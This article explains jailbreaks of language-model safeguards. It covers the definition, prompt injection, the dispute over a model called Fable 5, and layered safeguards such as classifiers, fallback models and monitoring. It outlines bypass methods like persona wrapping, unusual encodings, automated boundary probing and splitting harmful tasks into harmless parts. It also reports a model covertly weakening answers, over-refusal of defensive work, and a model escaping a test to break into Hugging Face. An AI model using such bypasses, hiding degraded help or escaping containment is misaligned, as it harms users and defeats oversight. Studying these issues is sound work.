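# Jailbreaks of Language Model Safeguards: What They Are, How They Are Patched, and How Officials and the Public Respond

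## What counts as a jailbreak

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a language model that gets past its safeguards and obtains output they are meant to block. It is also called a bypass. The term covers both a trick that gets one mildly restricted answer and a technique that gets nearly everything the developer wanted to restrict. Much of the public argument about jailbreaks arises because the term is so broad.

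A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, then train it further to act as an assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. The text the model receives is called the prompt. Some of it comes from the user, and some usually comes from the company running the service, which places standing instructions (the system prompt) before the user's words. Many models now also work as agents that read web pages, run programs and edit files, so the prompt can contain a lot of material that neither the user nor the company wrote.

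A model that can explain chemistry or repair software can also help someone make a poison or break into a computer system, and developers try to block such harmful uses. Anthropic's list of prohibited cybersecurity uses for Claude Fable 5, a model it released to the public on June 9, 2026, includes ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays), other malware, and sabotage of power and water systems. In its launch post, Anthropic added most requests about biology and chemistry, because of the risk of weapons, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival by collecting its answers. Safeguards include refusal training, which teaches the model to decline, and safety classifiers, separate automated systems that check the model's inputs and outputs.

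A jailbreak must meet both halves of the definition. If someone asks a plainly harmful question and the model answers it, the safeguards have a gap, but nobody has bypassed them. If someone talks a model into a rude tone or a strange persona but gets nothing the developer meant to withhold, the prompt has changed only the model's manner.

### From telephones to chatbots

The word "jailbreak" came to AI from mobile phones. Apple's first iPhone, in 2007, ran only software that Apple supplied, and hobbyists soon found flaws in its system that let them install other software. They called this jailbreaking because programmers already used "jail" for a walled-off part of a computer system. Most of them were unlocking their own phones, and in 2010 the US copyright authorities exempted the practice from the law against breaking digital locks.

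The term "jailbreak" is borrowed from phones and is a little misleading, because a headline saying that somebody has "jailbroken" a model suggests a lasting change. A jailbroken phone stays jailbroken until its owner restores the original software, but jailbreaking a language model does not change the program. The trick is in the prompt, may fail on the next attempt, and changes nothing for other users.

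OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and within weeks users were trading prompts called "Do Anything Now", or DAN. These asked the model to play a character who had no rules, then put the forbidden question to that character. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), reproduces an example from research by Xinyue Shen and colleagues in which the model refuses a harmful question asked alone but answers it when the DAN text is added. Users could add that text to almost any request, whether about hacking, weapons or prohibited sexual content. Developers trained later models to resist such prompts, users wrote new ones, and the DAN family is now mostly of historical interest. Attackers still use the same basic pattern, which CNAS describes as wrapping a request the model would refuse in additional content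 that gets the system to answer.

### What people confuse with a jailbreak

**Prompt injection** is the attack most often confused with jailbreaking, and specialists have argued over the distinction for years. In a jailbreak the attacker is normally the person typing, whereas in a prompt injection a third party hides hostile instructions in material that the model reads. For example, an assistant might read its owner's email and find a message containing an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The owner has asked for nothing improper and is the victim of the attack.

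The programmer Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", complained in a March 2024 post that people kept using it to mean jailbreaking. The two "are not the same thing", he wrote in the title (Willison, 2024). Jailbreaking attacks the safety filters built into a model, whereas prompt injection attacks an application that joins a developer's trusted instructions to somebody else's untrusted text. *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, a blog note, reproduces his wording. Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command, so by his test an attack is prompt injection only if the application joins trusted and untrusted text.

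One of the cases that Willison collected shows why the distinction matters. In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger built a web page that told an AI agent, an early version of Claude that could operate a desktop computer, to download a file and launch it. This is an ordinary request that no safety filter would block on its own. The problem was that the instruction came from the page, not the user.

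Not everyone separates jailbreaking from prompt injection. According to the security company Pillar Security, two widely used security catalogues, OWASP and MITRE ATLAS, class jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. Pillar grants that the grouping has some logic because both attacks steer a model through crafted input. Sander Schulhoff writes in Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* that an online exchange among specialists, including Willison, changed his mind on the matter. A September 2026 survey by Mia, Wu and colleagues probably offers the neatest treatment, separating how an attack enters from what it aims at. Under their rule, a prompt injection is also a jailbreak when it gets the system to break an explicit safety policy. Hidden text that only diverts an agent from one permitted task to another is a prompt injection but not a jailbreak.

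Developers test resistance to jailbreaks and to prompt injection separately. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document that accompanied Fable 5, has one section on attempts to break the cybersecurity safeguards and another on prompt injection. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted for selected partners, achieved the best result yet on an outside prompt-injection benchmark. Readers can infer very little from that score about how well Fable 5 resists jailbreaks.

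**Extraction of the system prompt** means getting a model to print the standing instructions that its operator gave it. The output makes for good screenshots because it looks like a secret. Some companies do treat it as one, and an attacker may learn something from reading it. Anthropic, however, publishes Claude's system prompts, does not try to prevent their extraction, and puts extraction outside the scope of its jailbreak work. People still extract them. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026, the researcher known as Pliny the Liberator published what he described as its system prompt within hours, at more than 270,000 characters, according to Penligent's *Claude Fable 5.1 System Prompt Leak*. Even a leak of that length reveals only instructions and does not answer a dangerous question.

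**Retraining** removes refusals by altering the model. Anyone can download the files of an open-weight model, and a person can then train it further on examples of compliance until it stops refusing. People often call the result a "jailbroken" model, and the telephone comparison does hold here, because the change is permanent and passes to everyone who copies the file. Retraining requires access to the files, which users of a hosted model such as Fable 5 do not have. The original developer can do little to repair a retrained model, since updates do not reach copies on other people's machines.

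**An ordinary wrong answer** involves no safeguard. A model that invents a court case or misstates a dose has made an error, and Anthropic's system card covers such errors under honesty. It is a more serious mistake to assume that a model is right because it has stopped refusing. A screenshot of a confident reply to a forbidden question is evidence that the refusal failed, but only someone with the relevant expertise can say whether the instructions in it would work.

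### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

CNAS divides jailbreaks into universal and nonuniversal ones. A universal jailbreak uses the same additional text to get prohibited answers to many different requests, possibly in unrelated fields, while a nonuniversal one works for one prompt or a few. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) has three categories, which depend on what the company calls the safety margin. This is a band of probably harmless requests that Anthropic sets its classifiers to block so that fewer harmful ones slip through.

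A hypothetical school runs a homework chatbot that must not reveal the answers to this term's exams. As a precaution, the school also blocks questions about last year's exam papers, which anyone can read on its website.

- A *minor* jailbreak gets into the safety margin and no further. A pupil finds a phrasing that makes the chatbot work through last year's algebra paper. The block has failed, and the pupil has gained nothing that the website did not already offer.
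- A *narrow* harmful jailbreak obtains something that the safeguards really exist to protect, but only a specific piece of it. A pupil gets the answer to question four of this term's chemistry examination, and the same phrasing fails on every other question.
- A *universal* jailbreak opens the whole class. A pupil finds one paragraph that, placed in front of any question, produces the answers to all of this term's examinations.

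"Minor" describes how little harm a jailbreak's output could do, while "narrow" and "universal" describe how much the jailbreak unblocks, so a finding can be both minor and narrow. Anthropic has used both words for one finding. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued on June 12, 2026, when a US order led the company to take the model offline, described the finding behind the order as a potential "narrow, non-universal jailbreak". On June 30 Anthropic placed all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported up to then in the minor category. Calling a jailbreak minor is the stronger claim, because it means the output was very unlikely to be harmful. Anthropic set the boundaries of its own safety margin, so outsiders have reason to examine the output before accepting that label.

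Developers' public assurances rely most on the universal category. At launch, Anthropic reported that outside testers working for rewards had spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, though the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had made progress towards one in a brief trial. By June 30 there was still none. This result is meaningful but covers only the worst category, and Anthropic itself expects many minor jailbreaks and some narrow harmful ones. Willison (2026) noted in June that the company kept saying nobody had found a universal jailbreak while it classed the finding behind the US order as narrow. In September, Anthropic said it had found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1. "Universal" describes breadth, while "critical" is the top grade on a scale that also weighs how easily an attacker could find and use the technique,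 so the assurances for the two models do not refer to the same test.

### The dispute over Fable 5

Within two days of Fable 5's release, Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous researcher with a long record of jailbreaks, announced that he had "liberated" it. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* gives the fullest account of the exchange that followed. Pliny said he had used sophisticated prompting methods involving several AI agents to draw out useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives. He posted screenshots and what he presented as the model's system prompt.

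Anthropic denied that this was a jailbreak of Fable 5's safety systems. A spokesperson told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak would have to bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help towards something like a biological weapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. In the company's view, Pliny had persuaded the model to continue despite its conversational refusals, a weakness that nearly all language models share. The strongest protections are classifiers that run separately from the model, and persuading the model does not switch them off. Anthropic also said that Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs, that the rest contained only general information from public sources, and that a wider review of recent usage had found no successful circumvention leading to dangerous content.

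The product's design may explain the point about outputs from elsewhere. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answers instead. If some of Pliny's screenshots showed answers from Opus 4.8, the classifiers had worked as intended and those answers came from the weaker model. This is a guess, because SecurityWeek does not report which model Anthropic meant.

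Pliny and Anthropic used different standards for success. Pliny counted it a success when the model gave useful answers on subjects that its restrictions covered. Anthropic counted a jailbreak only if it defeated the whole system, including the classifiers, and left someone better able to do serious harm. Willison's 2024 definition concerns filters built into the model itself, so Pliny's result would qualify if the screenshots are genuine. But Willison wrote before Anthropic had moved so much of the protection outside the model, and his definition now leaves out most of what prevents an attacker from getting a dangerous answer.

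Anthropic's reply also has a weakness. The classifiers it described at launch cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and the copying of the model, but not psychological manipulation. Protection against manipulation presumably depends largely on the model's own refusals, so intact classifiers for other subjects offer little reassurance.

The strict definition is also hard to reconcile with what Anthropic published three weeks later. Its June 30 scheme includes minor jailbreaks, which give no meaningful help towards serious harm. The same post lists training the model to decline among Anthropic's defences, so getting past a refusal is getting past a safeguard. By those terms, Pliny's result looks like a minor jailbreak of one layer, even as Anthropic describes it. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* attributes an even stricter standard to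 vendors such as Anthropic, under which a jailbreak must completely and reliably bypass every safety filter. That overstates Anthropic's position, since its categories include jailbreaks that unblock a single behaviour.

People who look for weaknesses need the broad definition, because a technique that only gets past refusals today may become one component of a worse attack later, and a developer that refuses to call it a jailbreak may never receive the report. The strict definition is better for a customer or an official deciding how worried to be. It requires that the output came from the model in question, that it got through all the layers, and that the person could not have found the same thing in a library. Its drawback is that the developer usually holds the evidence needed to apply it. In June, Anthropic examined the examples, reviewed the usage records and announced the verdict on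 its own product. Calling every bypass a jailbreak and then grading it separately for harm avoids most of this dispute. Anthropic's later severity scale works that way, with a grade of zero for findings that give an attacker nothing new.

The broad definition also makes it possible to count jailbreaks. The security company 0DIN keeps a catalogue of known jailbreaks and tests all of them against each new model. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reported that 130 of them worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5, which was withdrawn before testing finished. The fall is steep even allowing for the shorter test, and a strict definition would have hidden it. The count does not show how dangerous any of the 11 were.

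When a report says only "jailbroken", readers cannot tell which of these things has happened. The security writer Bruce Schneier wrote in a short post that the restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days" (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*), which could describe either a minor jailbreak or a universal one. Hall named Pliny's viral post as the immediate cause of the US order against Fable 5, but Anthropic and CNAS both trace the order to a different finding, by researchers at Amazon.

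## How a deployed model's safeguards work

Anthropic's reply to Pliny depended on having further safeguards behind the model's own refusals. Developers call this defence in depth. They assume every safeguard will sometimes fail, so they put several in a row, and an attacker who gets past one meets another.

Suppose someone gives the model the source code of an online shop, asks it to find security flaws, and then asks for a working demonstration of an attack on one of them. The same messages could come from the shop's owner, a tester the owner hired, or someone trying to steal customers' card numbers.

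GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey from an AI governance research institute, describes five kinds of safeguard. Developers complete two of them, filtering the training data and testing the model before release, before the shop request arrives. When it does, the model's later training shapes its response, and access control and monitoring also apply. Anthropic has described these safeguards for its Fable models, and OpenAI has done so for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026.

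### Account checks

How much help a user gets depends largely on their account. Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names. Anybody can use Fable 5.2, the November 2026 version, whose classifiers block most biology research, penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) and the writing of exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw). Organisations that want the more permissive Mythos 5.2 apply through separate verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). Enterprise customers outside the cybersecurity programme can still use Mythos 5.2 within Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws, presumably because the product limits what they can do with the model.

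OpenAI instead changes the settings of a single model, giving vetted defenders a configuration called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when testers asked for proof-of-concept exploits, which demonstrate that an attack works, Astra completed 2.4% of the tasks by default and 92% under Daybreak Blue. The outcome of the second half of the shop request therefore depends mostly on which account sends it.

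An account check does not show what the account holder plans to do today or whether a thief has logged in. OpenAI lists stolen accounts and approved users who do work outside what they were approved for among the risks it plans for.

### Refusal training

The model itself may decline a request. OpenAI has also trained Astra to apply a second, stricter boundary, which the company switches on for accounts it considers higher risk. Those accounts cannot get most of the dual-use help available to ordinary users.

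OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, so about one attack in twelve succeeded. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%, but the comparison favors Astra because OpenAI had other AI systems write the prompts specifically to defeat earlier GPT models. Astra's own figure is more informative because half the prompts came from an attacking system that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, so familiarity with the attacks cannot explain the whole result. The tests ran without the classifiers and other safeguards that surround the model in normal use.

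A model can consider the whole conversation when deciding whether to refuse a request, but usually not other conversations. Someone who asks for each part of an attack in a separate chat may therefore never send a request that looks worth refusing. An attacker can also keep arguing directly with the model, since the model itself makes the decision.

### Classifiers

Safety classifiers make their decisions separately from the model, so arguing with the model cannot change them. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains how the company makes a classifier. Staff write a set of rules for what to block and what to allow, which they call a constitution, then create training examples from the rules and train the classifier on them.

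OpenAI checks conversations in two tiers. A fast classifier checks only whether a conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model trained to reason about safety identifies what kind of threat the response poses, if any, and blocks high-risk responses. Most conversations are about other subjects, so the slower model doesn't have to check them.

For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that read the model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. When patterns in those numbers indicate that harmful content may follow, the system pauses the answer while a separate check examines the content, then either cancels the answer or lets it continue.

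Each position has a weakness. A classifier on the request acts early but has to predict what the answer will contain. A classifier on the output can catch a dangerous reply to an innocent-looking question, but only once the model has begun to write it. Activation classifiers probably depend less on wording, but OpenAI has to train them separately for each model because the activation patterns differ. OpenAI's tiers work in series, so if no fast classifier flags a conversation, the slower model never checks it. Attackers can evade any of these classifiers by disguising a request.

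In the shop example, these classifiers might allow the search for flaws, depending on how subtle the flaws are. They are meant to stop the demonstration of an attack.

### The fallback model

Fable 5.2 passes blocked cybersecurity requests to Claude Opus 4.8, as Fable 5 did, but blocked biology requests now go to Claude Opus 5. In its June launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic promised to tell users whenever a request was passed to Opus and argued that an answer from Opus was far better than an outright refusal. OpenAI's system card describes blocking the response rather than passing the request to a weaker model.

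The fallback is better for honest users, but it gives an attacker a second target. The software blogger paddo (2026) noticed in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model. This is partly good news, because the attackers never got the stronger model to comply. But the arrangement is only as safe as Opus, which can also be used for harm. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes suspected state-sponsored groups and criminals using its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models.

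### Stored traffic and account bans

Some misuse can be detected only by looking at many requests together, so Anthropic keeps all traffic to Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. It says that it will not train models on the data and that it logs every time a person views it. The rule is awkward for companies whose contracts or regulators forbid outside storage. In November 2026, Anthropic opened a public beta of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which flags misuse spread across many requests while keeping the conversations in the customer's own cloud (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*).

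Nobody can read all this traffic, so the company needs a way to choose which conversations people review. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Anthropic has used since June. After each reply, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the conversation. Claude states whether the request may have been harmful, what kind of harm was involved, whether it refused, and how urgently a person should review the conversation. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation.

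On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had marked as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. Because these rates were measured against another classifier, they do not account for misuse that both systems missed. A more persuasive result is that self-assessment has reportedly uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

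These checks happen after the attacker has the answer, but they still help because serious harm usually takes more than one answer. In its planning for biological weapons misuse, OpenAI assumes that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help across many steps, which would give the company several chances to notice.

The next step is usually a decision about the account. OpenAI may monitor the account more closely, move it to a stricter configuration, invite the user to apply for trusted access, restrict certain abilities, or suspend or ban it. Businesses that build products on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each of their users, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off everyone else. The company admits that enforcement by account is "a coarse tool" and will affect some defenders. Determined attackers can also switch to other models. *The safety penalty*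 (Bianco, 2026), an article for Cisco's security research group Talos, says that state-sponsored groups banned from the leading services moved their work to models they host themselves.

### The threshold and the safety margin

A classifier in effect scores how likely each request is to be harmful, and the developer chooses the score at which blocking begins. Lowering that threshold blocks more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones.

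The following numbers are illustrative and describe no real product. A service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful.

| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 950 (95%) | 990 (99%) |
| Harmful requests missed | 50 | 10 |
| Harmless requests wrongly blocked | 9,990 (1%) | 29,970 (3%) |
| Share of all blocked requests that are harmful | about 9% | about 3% |

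Even the looser setting blocks only 1% of harmless requests, but harmful requests are so rare that this amounts to roughly ten harmless requests blocked for every harmful one. The stricter setting blocks 40 more harmful requests and 19,980 more harmless ones, or about 500 harmless requests for each additional harmful one. That tradeoff is terrible if the 40 are pranks, but excellent if any of them would have helped somebody build a weapon.

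The stricter threshold also makes an attacker much easier to spot in stored traffic, a benefit the table leaves out. If each attempt had an independent chance of getting through, an attacker using one account would need about 20 suspicious requests on average to succeed under the looser threshold and 100 under the stricter one.

Anthropic creates a safety margin by setting the classifier's threshold strictly. With a wide margin, a request "has to look very clearly safe" to get through, in Anthropic's words. The company gave Fable 5 a much larger margin than it had used in any earlier launch. A wide margin also helps against jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that shifts the classifier's judgement only slightly remains minor.

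A developer can also reduce false positives without letting through more harmful requests, by training a classifier that better distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked. In August 2026 it rewrote the rules, retrained the classifier and reported about 85% fewer biology fallbacks, mostly on everyday questions about symptoms, laboratory results and the like. It still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design. Retraining can also increase false positives. The classifier Anthropic added after the June dispute blocks more harmless coding requests than its predecessor.

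### Why intent is hard to read

No classifier could perfectly separate harmful requests from harmless ones, because the text often lacks the information needed to tell them apart. The four categories that Anthropic published for Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers illustrate the problem.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, removing stolen data from a victim's network | Block everything |
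| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that existing tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as safety margin |
| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, and treat any block as a false positive |

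A professional penetration tester and an attacker take the same steps in the same order. Anthropic says the difference is context: "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" The authorisation is in a contract that the classifier can't access, and a user's claim to have permission doesn't prove it, because an attacker can make the same claim.

Some of the boundaries between benign and prohibited requests depend only on the user's purpose. For example, a user may paste the same malicious code into the chat to study it, which is benign, or to debug it, which is prohibited. The prohibited category also includes techniques that defenders regularly use, such as evading security software. Anthropic blocks these because attackers gain far more from them than defenders do.

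The rule about finding flaws is even odder, because the category depends on the result. A search is low-risk if other tools could have found the same flaws and high-risk if only Fable could. When the shop owner submits the code, nobody knows which kind of flaw it contains. A classifier that reads only the request can't determine the category, and with a wide safety margin it will often classify the search as high-risk.

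Biology has the same difficulty. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, whose developers isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

### The hidden safeguards of June 2026

Fable 5's visible fallbacks annoyed people, but a hidden safeguard caused a much bigger controversy. A paragraph in the model's 319-page system card disclosed that Fable would deliberately give weaker help with frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure that trains large models, without users knowing when it did so. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected the measure to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

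Researchers objected within hours of the launch on June 9. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Anthropic backed down late the next day. A spokesperson said the company had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that requests of this kind would now go openly to Opus 4.8.

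Anthropic was right to reverse its policy of silently weakening answers. Hiding a safeguard makes it harder to evade, because an attacker who sees a block knows which wording failed and can adjust and try again. But a silently weakened answer also misleads every honest user whom the classifier flags by mistake. A researcher who gets poor code from Fable cannot tell whether the model is bad at the task or the safeguard weakened the answer, and so cannot trust a measurement of the model's ability. The policy affected only 0.03% of traffic, but no user could know whether they were in that share.

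### What overblocking costs, and what it buys

At launch, Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but the blocks were spread unevenly. The day after the launch, a journalist at Understanding AI asked Fable "What is protein?" and the classifiers sent the question to the weaker model. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when evaluators counted refusals as failures, which moved it from second place to 94th. According to paddo, Anthropic's own figures for Fable 5.1 show that the cybersecurity safeguards lowered its score on Terminal-Bench, a coding test, by 5.1 points on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

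The most serious complaints come from people who defend computer systems. Fable's new classifier flagged routine coding and debugging more often. In *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Luta Security founder Katie Moussouris argues that this is the daily work of defence. She writes that most of the organisations in greatest need of help will never qualify for Mythos, while attackers can use open-weight and foreign models.

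Bianco calls the burden a "safety penalty" and gives an example from July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's usual cloud model refused to help with the forensic investigation, so staff lost time switching to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. Most companies lack the expertise Hugging Face had to make that switch during an attack.

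Before Astra's release, OpenAI warned that extra checks would also sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. It expected more disruption at launch than it wanted in the long run.

Anthropic replies that overblocking makes the model safer and available sooner. It says a narrower biology classifier would have taken weeks or months longer to build, which would have delayed the model for everyone else. A single misuse in biology could also be catastrophic. The company's September threat report offers some support, since only one of its misuse cases involved Fable or Mythos-class models, and that was an attempt to copy a model's abilities. This evidence is weak because Fable had been public for less than three of the nine months the report covers, the report describes only selected cases that Anthropic detected, and attackers had plenty of less restricted models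 to choose from.

The reply is strongest in biology, where the worst outcome is irreversible and a student who gets an answer from Opus loses little. It is weaker in cybersecurity, because blocking a defender can leave a system open to attack. Moussouris and Bianco are right that a block achieves little when an attacker can get the same help from a model that does not refuse. But their argument does not apply to the abilities that only the strongest models have, which Anthropic most wants to protect. The reasonable dispute is over the safety margin, where most of the blocked work is defensive and the block is mainly meant to stop something worse from getting through.

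Some of that margin turned out to be unnecessary. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says the newer model's safeguards are just as robust. If so, many of the earlier blocks let Anthropic release Fable 5.1 sooner, but they also kept defenders from using it for some legitimate work.

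## Why safeguards can be bypassed

Researchers have understood some of the main causes of bypasses since 2023, when refusal training was the safeguard they studied most.

### Two failures of safety training

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, blamed two features of safety training for the jailbreaks then circulating.

One reason safeguards can be bypassed is what researchers have called *competing objectives*. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harm. Most requests are compatible with all three aims, but a jailbreak of this kind makes them conflict. If a prompt dictates the form of the reply so that a refusal would break the instructions, the training to follow instructions and continue text plausibly favours an answer. When the researchers reversed instructions of this kind, the model gave no restricted answers.

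The other was *mismatched generalisation*. A model first learns from an enormous range of text, including rare languages, odd formats and various encodings. Safety training uses far fewer examples, mostly in ordinary prose. The model may therefore understand a request in an unusual encoding without having been trained to refuse it.

Attacks built on these two ideas worked on all 32 requests in a set drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming, which the companies had used to improve GPT-4 and an early Claude. The researchers counted any on-topic answer as a success, without checking its accuracy.

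Those models are long obsolete, but researchers still use the explanation. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests it by combining techniques that a model can resist individually. Mia and colleagues likewise found that a modern model that consistently refuses plainly harmful requests may still be vulnerable to a jailbreak.

Wei and colleagues doubted that larger models would solve the problem, since a larger model can interpret even more kinds of input that safety training might miss. They argued for "safety-capability parity", meaning safeguards as sophisticated as the model they protect. Separate classifiers avoid the competing objectives of helpfulness and safety because they aren't trained to be helpful. They do less to close the gap between the inputs a model can interpret and those its safeguards cover. A classifier has to be fast and cheap to run, so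 it is usually smaller than the model and may fail to decode a disguised request that the model decodes easily.

### Errors in a learned boundary

Nobody can write a complete rule for which requests are harmful, so a classifier learns the boundary between harmful and harmless requests from examples. It then applies that boundary to new prompts and will misclassify some of them.

A low error rate doesn't guarantee that a classifier is hard to bypass. Classifiers turn text into long lists of numbers, and each list is a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has numbers. With so many dimensions, even a tiny set of errors can lie close to almost every point. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, proved that for any classifier on a simple artificial dataset, the error rate alone limits how far the average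 point can be from the nearest error.

If a classifier mislabels 1% of the points spread evenly over a sphere in 1,000 dimensions, the average distance from a point to the nearest error is at most about 5% of the typical distance between two random points. Cutting the error rate ten-thousandfold, to one in a million, only roughly doubles that limit, to about 11%.

Real prompts are not spread evenly over a sphere, and many nearby points match no sentence that anyone could type. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), discussing the same geometry for images, calls it "a warning about geometry, not a proof that real-image robustness is impossible". The warning still applies to published accuracy figures, because they measure accuracy on ordinary traffic, while an attacker searches for the errors.

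### What repeated queries reveal

A safeguard's errors do harm only if someone can find them, but the safeguard reveals a little information each time it acts. If it blocks one version of a request and allows a slightly different one, the boundary between blocked and allowed requests lies somewhere between the two. With enough attempts, an attacker can trace that boundary without seeing inside the system. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026) points out that the defender has to block a wide range of strategies, while the attacker needs only one that works.

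Software now does much of this searching. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) automated it in early 2026, and its paper *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that the method found universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers using only whether each attempt was blocked or allowed. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents with access to a model's internals devised attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones. Defenders can use automated search too. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how Google used it to improve both its misuse detectors and the attacks it tests them with.

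A developer could withhold the information by hiding its decisions, but it would then be weakening answers without telling users, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 until researchers objected.

### Why a bypass can work on another model

A jailbreak developed on one model sometimes transfers to another that its developer has never used. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) tested 10,329 adversarial prompts on 20 open-weight models and compared every pair. A prompt was more likely to transfer if it worked reliably on the original model and if the two models represented ordinary, harmless text in similar ways. No very similar pair showed weak transfer. Jailbreaks also transferred better after some models were trained to imitate others' harmless answers, which suggests that similarity is a cause of transfer. Companies train their models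 on overlapping text by similar methods, so the models are likely to share some weaknesses.

Even so, most attacks work on few models, if any. *APort Vault* (2026), a test of AI agents that authorise payments, replayed 2,809 attacks against 14 models, excluding a level at which the agents were instructed to comply. Only 83 succeeded against any model. About half of those succeeded against exactly one, and none succeeded against more than five.

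Whether an attack transfers to other models also depends on which model it worked on first. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public prompt injection competition. The 44 attacks that worked on Claude Opus 4.5, one of the most robust models, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the others. None of the attacks that worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, a much weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5. Jailbreaks may transfer differently from prompt injections. If they follow the same pattern, a developer that learns of a bypass in a well-defended model should warn its competitors, while a bypass in a weak model is little evidence that strong models are vulnerable.

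Defences can also transfer between models. Helm and colleagues tested protective instructions tuned for one model on others in a group of 82. The instructions worked better on models that behaved like the original, and tuning them for three well-chosen models was enough to cover the group.

### Harmful tasks in harmless parts

The hypothetical school's chatbot must not answer question four of this term's chemistry examination. But a pupil can ask it to explain the type of reaction, later ask for a constant, and then ask it to check some arithmetic. Each request is ordinary homework help, and a chatbot that blocked such requests would be useless to everyone else. The pupil cheats by combining the answers outside the chatbot, where its safeguards can't detect it.

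Real misuse can involve questions that seem harmless on their own. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) cites the man who detonated a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. He had asked ChatGPT about things like the speed of ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, rather than how to build a bomb.

The same researchers tested 50 biology questions that well-guarded models usually refuse and weak models get wrong. GPT-5 answered correctly about 1% of the time when asked directly and at most 19% of the time under conventional jailbreaks. A weak model that broke each question into parts and combined GPT-5's answers was right 51% of the time. The questions were multiple choice, so some of the correct answers were lucky guesses.

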